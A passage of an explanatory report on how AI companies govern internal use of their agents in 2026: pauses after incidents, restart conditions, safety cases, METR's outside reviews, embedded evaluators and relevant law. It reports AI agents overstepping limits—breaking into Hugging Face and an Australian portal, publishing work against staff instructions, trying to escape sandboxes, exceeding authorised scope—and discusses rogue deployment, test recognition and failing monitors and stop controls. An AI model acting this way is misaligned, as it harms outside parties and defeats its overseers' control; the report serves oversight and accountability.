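As far as is known, the model did little harm in those two and a half hours. But the July agents had spread across several groups of Hugging Face servers in under 13 hours, so a delay this long could matter a great deal with a different model.

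### Time from alarm to repair

A company can track how long each serious fault takes to repair and use this to judge whether its safeguards are falling behind. The average number of faults awaiting repair equals the number found each week multiplied by the average repair time in weeks. If staff find two serious faults a week and each takes three weeks to repair, about six are open at any time. If the company then runs more agents and finds six a week, about 18 are open, even though each repair still takes three weeks. The company could set a limit on open faults in advance, say ten, above which it stops adding agents or pauses the riskiest work.

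Measured response time depends on which event it is counted from. OpenAI took its first steps to contain the agents that had attacked Hugging Face about a day after the alert of 19 July, but nearly ten weeks after the first note on the message board. Recording both times would show whether the company is slow to notice a problem or slow to act on it.

A company should count a fault as repaired, and stop the clock on it, only once the repair is running and testers can no longer reproduce the failure. One flaw that OpenAI's testing agents found was in Brotli, the data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anybody knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Most users went without the repair for about eight months.

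The record should also include how long the company took to notify people outside it, since they may need to make repairs of their own. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency whose Medicare statistics portal its agents had breached, according to Tom's Hardware.

The company also has to decide which faults are serious. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, most of which had caused no harm outside the companies. Some were failed attempts, and others came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. If every incident counted towards a limit, work would never resume. But a company that wants to keep working can lower its count by calling faults minor, so somebody outside the research teams should grade them.

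### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has disclosed several pauses since July. Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026.

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, disclosed in July | The model acted outside its authority during internal use | Internal access to one model | Not known | New safeguards, tested on the failures staff had seen |
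| OpenAI's research clusters, July | The Hugging Face incident | Use of its most advanced models where they could run code or might reach the internet | Different for each workload; some still paused on 18 August | Each workload meets the new security rules |
| OpenAI's training, August | The same incident, and signs of critical cyber capabilities in Astra | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
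| OpenAI's largest planned run, August | The same | One large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | The breach of 20 September | Training, testing and use with tools | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards and better alignment |
| Anthropic, August | Apparently the break-ins during cyber tests that it disclosed in July | External cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Not known |

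Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives a score for each attempt. It needs particular care because the model may have tools and may get a better score by breaking a rule.

The August training pause covered models that OpenAI intended to deploy, but the company had no plans to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An internal research model also caused the September incident. OpenAI's other restrictions on its research clusters covered part of this gap. Still, a pause limited to models meant for customers can leave out some of the riskiest ones, since a company may give an experimental model less safety training than a product.

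The delayed large run had the most useful condition in the table. While the run was on hold, OpenAI trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI wrote in September that it had held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer than the two-week pause, so it did not resume everything when that pause ended.

### How the September pause ended

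OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had tested its research environments with teams of agents, fixed the faults they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI counts the 11 days from the incident, but it announced the wider pause some days later, so some of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

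During the pause, OpenAI found many more faults than the one that had caused it. After July, the company had removed many of the connections between its research systems and the internet but kept some for logging, performance measurements and checking logins. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying its testing agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of these services. If OpenAI had repaired only the service involved on 20 September, its models would have returned to an environment with many other ways out. This is good evidence for pausing more than the run in which a problem is noticed.

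The evidence for restarting did not fully cover the condition OpenAI had set. It had said it would wait for both additional safeguards and alignment improvements, but most of what it published about the restart concerned containment. OpenAI was also the only judge of whether it had met the condition. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not question the evidence beforehand.

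Work has not fully returned to what it was before the pause, because the models still train without live internet access. The next restart will also have to account for large-scale attacks by OpenAI's own agents, which are now part of its safety cases, as ETV Bharat reported.

### Returning access gradually

OpenAI handled its long-horizon model in smaller steps. This model had published its method for a training contest even though staff had told it to post only on Slack. The method, which OpenAI calls PowerCool, is a new way of reducing the size of a model's adjustments towards the end of training, and it improved the result significantly. OpenAI attributes both the valuable research and the broken instruction to the model's persistence.

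OpenAI withdrew access to the model, built safeguards based on the failures it had seen, and then gave staff limited access again under closer monitoring. It did not make the model give up sooner, which would have defeated the purpose of building it.

Limited access has to last long enough to reveal rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in 1,000 sessions, and 20 researchers run ten sessions a day each. They will see it about once every five days, and they need 15 days for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the company gives access to 5,000 people after a first week without the fault, and they also run ten sessions a day each, it will appear about 50 times a day. These numbers are invented, but a company can make the same calculation with its own before it decides how long each stage should last.

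The researchers in the first group should also use the model for the kind of work that caused the trouble. If the model misbehaved on long, difficult projects and its first users ask it only to tidy code, even a month without problems will provide little evidence of how it will behave on the next long project. The company can give long, difficult projects to a few people and keep the network restrictions in place while the projects run.

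A workable condition for restarting would state how often the model may attempt something forbidden, how often the safeguards must catch it, and how much damage a missed attempt could do. The company cannot insist that the model never misbehave. In two new tests without safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape or tamper with its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs, although Anthropic stressed that the task was impossible without escaping. Tom's Hardware reports that some experts who spoke to Axios doubted that companies could bring the risk to zero.

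### Holding back a release

In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Stopping a release protects customers and the people their agents might affect. The company can still use the model internally, where a model that exceeds its authority may be more dangerous because it often has broader permissions.

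OpenAI's September pause covered internal use of its most capable models with tools, but internal use resumed on 1 October while the release of GPT-6.1 Astra remained on hold. If Astra was among the models brought back into use, staff could then use a model that the company considered unready for the public. This can be reasonable, because researchers have to run a model to find out why it exceeds its authority, and they can do so in a sandbox with no access to real projects. Letting the same model edit the company's training code would be much harder to justify.

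When a company shelves a release for safety reasons, it should decide separately how the model may be used internally. It could return the model to the research stage, where OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and limit access to the people who study its faults. Otherwise, shelving the release may look cautious from outside but leave the riskiest use, which is inside the company, unchanged.

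### Partial and full pauses

A partial pause stops the work that seems most dangerous and lets the rest continue. It disrupts less work, and safety researchers can keep using the models they study. But the company has to know which work is dangerous, and OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests this is hard. Its monitors did not cover the cyber tests that led to the July attack. A full pause doesn't require the company to identify the dangerous work, and it is easier to check because any activity would violate it.

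None of the companies paused completely. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but it decides for itself when the risk is unacceptable.

A short pause may directly set a company back less than the companies' reluctance suggests. Suppose the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months. If one of two equal companies stops completely for two weeks, its rival's models will then handle tasks about 8 percent longer. OpenAI's pauses in August and September totaled 25 days, which would have given an equal rival a lead of about 15 percent if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped, but much of its research continued. The setback could be larger if a rival's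 small lead then grows, and Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to lose the most by holding back when they are competing for such a lead.

Competitors can also make a pause embarrassing. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted some of its own tests and training environments. The two companies' problems may have been quite different. But if a pause looks like an admission of failure, a company has a reason to hide it or describe it as something else.

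Earlier in August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. By late September, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused before and expected to do so again.

Pauses could become less effective if every one ends after about two weeks. Research teams may start to plan for the restart date and treat the evidence for restarting as a formality, and reviewers who have approved several restarts without trouble may look less closely at the next one. The September pause stopped a wider range of work than the August training pause but ended sooner, possibly because OpenAI had become better at repairs or had accepted less evidence.

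The argument for pausing small pieces of work is that a company that has never done so will struggle to stop a large one. Each pause shows which systems depend on the paused model, who has the authority to act, and whether the controls work. OpenAI learned from incidents that its automatic stop could fail, and that a version of a model could still be running when it thought it had stopped them all. It would be much worse to discover either problem while trying to stop every agent in the company.

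This seems right, provided that restarting doesn't become automatic. A company can check by recording how often reviewers refuse a restart or ask for more evidence. If they approve 20 requests in a row, it could submit a deliberately flawed one, such as one that omits a failed test, and see whether they notice. It can also practise stopping without waiting for an incident. It could suspend all tool use by its most capable agents for one unannounced day twice a year, which would lose about half a percent of its working time, and find out what kept running.

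## Showing outsiders that the measures are enough

OpenAI judged its own safeguards when it restarted training in October 2026, and other AI companies do the same. If a company judges wrongly, outsiders may suffer, as Hugging Face did, so they have good reason to want more than the company's word.

### How to build a safety case for internal use

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which show that a system is acceptably safe only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The context is especially important for an internal agent because the company can change that context in an afternoon by giving the agent a new tool. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that developers can use safety cases to make decisions about internal deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Someone still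 has to decide which risks are acceptable, preferably before seeing the test results.

Suppose an agent writes code for experiments, which a researcher then runs. The company wants to let the agent start small training runs itself. A short safety case, with invented details, might look like this:

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next 30 days, the agent can start small training runs without an unacceptable risk to other research or to future models |
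| Conditions | One model version and one project; at most 50 copies, sharing 500 chip-hours a day; no internet; no access to safety tests or monitors; staff repeat any experiment before relying on it for a future model |
| Evidence | Testers with the new permissions could not get past the limits; monitors and reviewers caught 57 of 60 planted flaws; staff stopped every copy within a minute in an unannounced drill |
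| The case lapses if | The model, its tools or its permissions change; a monitor goes offline; testers get past a limit; nobody can explain a serious flag; staff use a result without repeating the experiment; or 30 days pass |

A catch rate of 57 out of 60 is 95 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be as low as 88 percent. About one in eight harmful actions might then get through, perhaps more if the agent did something the testers had not thought of. The case therefore depends heavily on its conditions, which limit the damage from any harmful action that nobody catches. The agent could waste at most 15,000 chip-hours in 30 days. It could also falsify a result, but staff would have a chance to notice when they repeated the experiment.

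If a busy team skips the repetition and uses the agent's results to choose training data for the next model, the case no longer holds, even though the agent has not changed. Without a list of events that invalidate the case, the team might assume that last month's approval still applies.

A company that writes its own safety case will naturally look for evidence that supports it, so someone else should look for its flaws. Anthropic tried this in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the argument with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

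On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published a proposal to require safety documentation before advanced training runs continue. This would extend safety cases to training, when a model may already be able to cause harm, as the breach eight days earlier had shown. OpenAI has evidently started to write safety cases, but it does not appear to have published one for a training run, so outsiders can judge the proposal but not the quality of the arguments.

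### METR's assessment of four companies

An outsider can also make the assessment without waiting for a company to write an argument. METR did this for agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

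METR assessed each company's internal use of AI as a whole, without waiting for the release of a particular model.

The assessment asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment, and sorted the evidence as a detective might:

- Means: what harmful actions were the agents able to take?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed, given the company's safeguards?

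A rogue deployment needs all three to succeed, so a company can reduce the risk by removing any one of them. Opportunity is probably the easiest to work on, because a company can test its own barriers more reliably than it can test an agent's motives.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three, at least for small rogue deployments. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust, so a company that seriously tried to find and stop one would probably have succeeded. METR expected stopping them to get substantially harder within months as agents improved, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

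The July break-in at Hugging Face somewhat supports this concern. But the agents were not trying to survive a determined shutdown, so the incident is little evidence of how robust a rogue deployment could have been by then.

The companies had no right to approve METR's final report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and readers would not have known that it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

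METR depends on good relations with the companies and acknowledges that this affected its work. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell from the report which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards.

### Anthropic's argument about its own agents

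Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is probably the closest thing to a public safety case for using AI models internally. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it used its most capable models extensively for research and engineering. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low.

Anthropic supports that rating with eight claims, which fit together roughly as follows:

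- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly.
- Known misalignment is expected to do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in particular situations is expected to do little harm.
- If known or situation-specific misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would be likely to prevent it.
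- If the misalignment were unnoticed and general, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
- The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, so its argument relies on the claim that this kind of misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

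Four moderate reasons can make a strong case together if they don't share a weakness. But Anthropic also says that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier models less relevant. It adds that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would weaken the alignment assessment. The earlier "Hacker-Opus" experiment, in which standard tests failed to detect a deliberately misaligned model, is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

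Anthropic also considers external use less likely than internal use to lead to a catastrophe through these kinds of misalignment. This judgement supports giving internal agents at least as much scrutiny as products.

The August ratings were less reassuring than those in Anthropic's first such report, from February. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because models now score too well on its best tests for the results to be informative.

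### A condition that nobody had checked

The August report also disclosed a failure that shows how a safety argument can rest on a false assumption. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). About 50,000 contractors used these platforms, and 133 million conversations passed through them.

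A setting meant only for Anthropic's employees had turned off both the filters and the logging. The company's monitoring could not reveal the problem, because the conversations never reached it. Anthropic later had a model search the original transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as suspicious. Staff read 62 of those closely and found no clear malicious use.

Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report, so a reviewer could have checked every claim in the report and still missed the problem. Finding it would have required someone with access to Anthropic's systems to ask which conversations the filters covered. Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made it more likely that there were other unknown problems.

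The company also asked Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers, to judge the report's honesty after reading internal documents. The model called the report mostly candid, but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it. Praise from a model under assessment would be weak evidence, but specific criticism is useful because people can check it. The public cannot fully check this criticism, however, because the incident remains undisclosed.

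thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was initially sceptical of these reports but now thinks they reveal a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He took the August report as moderately good news, on the assumption that the company had not silently left out the worst. Only someone with access to the company's records can test that assumption.

### What METR made of it

METR's review of the misalignment argument came out on 20 October. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

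Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it, but not whether the description was accurate. The filter failure shows why this limit matters. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

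For the automated-research section, METR had a private version of the report and much other data. It again agreed that the risk was low but, as described earlier, thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The greater access let METR test a specific judgement that mattered for what Anthropic should do next, though it did not make METR's verdict about catastrophe more alarming.

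Outside review can help improve an argument as well as assess it. METR agreed with the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February report but found the evidence for it inadequate. After that review, Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review that anticipated them.

In all three cases, METR was more comfortable with Anthropic's conclusion than with some part of the reasoning behind it. METR may have had good reason to be, since it tests many models itself. But a safety case should persuade a careful reader who lacks that background. If its conclusion is right for reasons the safety case doesn't state, readers will have little warning when the conclusion becomes wrong.

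### Reports, investigations and embedded evaluators

Writing periodic reports makes a company look at all its risks together, including those that have not yet caused trouble. Anthropic plans to publish one every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that the company says only that it will "work towards" comprehensive outside review. The reports also go out of date quickly. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's two reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after that date. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it would have grown by about 75 to 90 percent by the time the reviews appeared.

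An incident investigation starts from something that went wrong, so it depends less on what a company thought to test. Investigators can compare what the safeguards were supposed to do with what they actually did. But the harm has already happened, and the company may decide how far back investigators can look. METR and Redwood Research examined only one week of OpenAI's July incident, and most of the warnings that OpenAI had missed fell outside that week.

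Embedded evaluators work inside a company while it trains models and decides how to use them. They might notice a bad assumption before it appears in a report or causes an incident. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR staff "employee-like" access.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic plans two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

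In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and warns that no one will review what they don't reach. With about 30,000 agents at work in August, each evaluator would have had 5,000 to watch.

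Six people could still learn a lot if they tested Anthropic's oversight instead of trying to duplicate it. They could plant flaws that only they knew about, choose their own samples of agent transcripts, or pick one safeguard a month and check whether it covers everything the company thinks it does. That last check might have caught the missing filters. But they could not check every safeguard this way, so Krell is right that Anthropic should add evaluators as its agents become more numerous and capable.

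### More access, more redactions

METR's four recent arrangements with AI companies show how the terms vary:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | What a company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, published in May | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information at four companies | Leave silently; redact or anonymise its own information |
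| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, published in October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact the review |
| Assessment of Anthropic's pace, published in November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information, but not hide that it had done so |
| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic, from October | Most of what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question |

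Nothing was redacted from the October review, but METR had seen little sensitive material. METR saw far more for the assessment of Anthropic's pace, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Wider access may therefore give METR better evidence for its conclusions without making them any easier for the public to check.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions frustrated critics who already doubted METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. One sceptic of rapid AI acceleration wrote that the November report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

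The terms of outside review are still changing. According to CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because an employee may not mention a skipped test when a manager is in the room.

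### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A month earlier, it had chosen the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended.

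Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A harsh evaluation of Claude could therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps its clients adopt.

On the day Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. The partnership seems clearly to break the first rule. Anthropic is also funding Accenture's work directly, which the second rule permits as long as the money doesn't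 depend on the results.

Unlike METR, Accenture can assign large numbers of people to the job. It will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Anthropic will use other evaluators. If several evaluators examine the same safeguards and publish separately, one that is too lenient may stand out. This works only if they have similar access and freedom to publish, which Anthropic's tiers do not provide.

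METR plans to pay for its embedded work from its own funds. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even without a financial stake, METR needs access, which a company can withdraw.

Anthropic agrees that funding should eventually come from a pool or from governments. A pool would help most if someone other than the companies also chose each company's evaluator. Otherwise an evaluator would still have to please the company to be invited back.

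### What the law requires for internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models more directly than most AI laws do. Developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from this internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months.

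SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the incidents of 2026 might fall outside both definitions, even though a regulator would want to know about them.

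New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law and treats internal use in much the same way, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet them. Signatories agree to assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models throughout each model's life, and to report on this to the EU's AI Office when they put the model on the market.

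The EU rules are less clear about a model that never reaches the market. A recital to the AI Act exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A company might argue that a research agent fits this description, but a regulator could answer that the agent is essential to the company's products because it builds them.

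Companies are already interpreting the law as covering little of their internal use. OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The framework covers models used by outsiders and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around oversight. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, criticised Anthropic for adopting a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic needs the flexibility.

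Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law, which could affect Illinois's SB 315 and the laws in California and New York. In September the leading developers promised the White House they would work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that agreement is voluntary.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper studied American and European rules from 2025 and identified three ways internal systems can escape the oversight lawmakers intended.

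First, a rule's scope can be unclear. If a rule applies when a company deploys a model, and deployment means offering the model to customers, the rule may not cover agents the company uses internally. OpenAI's phrase "in some cases" also leaves unclear which internal uses its framework covers.

Another gap is that an assessment can go out of date when the system changes. A company might assess an agent in January, connect it to the training code in February and let it run unsupervised in March. By then, the January assessment would no longer describe the system in use. A safety case with clear lapse conditions addresses this better than a fixed quarterly schedule, because the February change would require a new assessment.

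Regulators also know much less than the companies do. Even a diligent regulator would not know what to ask about a project it had never heard of.

Several proposals would narrow this last gap. METR wants outside assessment of internal use to become regular practice across the industry, with clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public. It would also help if companies published the figures that Pistillo and colleagues call for and warned governments promptly, as Clymer and colleagues recommend.

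Lawmakers could start by requiring companies to report facts they already record, such as the date when staff began using a new model, the broad permissions they gave it and any serious attempt by the model to exceed them. A regulator could then see that an agent had gained access to training code and ask for the safety case. This rule would cost little and would not require anyone to decide in advance which models are dangerous.

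### The case for confidentiality

Companies have some good reasons to keep details secret. Anthropic says parts of its safety evidence could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive information about training. A description of an unfixed weakness could show an attacker what to target.

Another reason for the redactions is specific to automated research. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic fears that the redacted details could help other developers go faster, and that would increase the danger METR was trying to measure. He accepts in ETV Bharat's report that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, and says Anthropic is still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

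This is a stronger reason for withholding a training technique than for withholding a failure rate. A competitor would learn little about building models from hearing that monitors missed a fifth of planted flaws or that a stop command failed. Companies may withhold such results to avoid embarrassment, and the public can't tell from a blacked-out paragraph which reason applied.

An outside evaluator who has seen the full text can help readers judge a redacted report. In March 2026, METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discussed the redactions planned for the public version and found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. Readers still could not inspect the redacted evidence, but they had an informed opinion from outside the company.

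SB 53 lets the state see some information that the public can't. The state keeps companies' summaries of internal risk out of public records, so companies have one less excuse to leave things out of the summaries. If a company redacts its published safety documents, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Lawmakers could also require the company to review each redaction after a fixed period, such as six months. By then the company will have repaired many of the weaknesses it redacted, and competitors may have discovered many of the redacted techniques for themselves.
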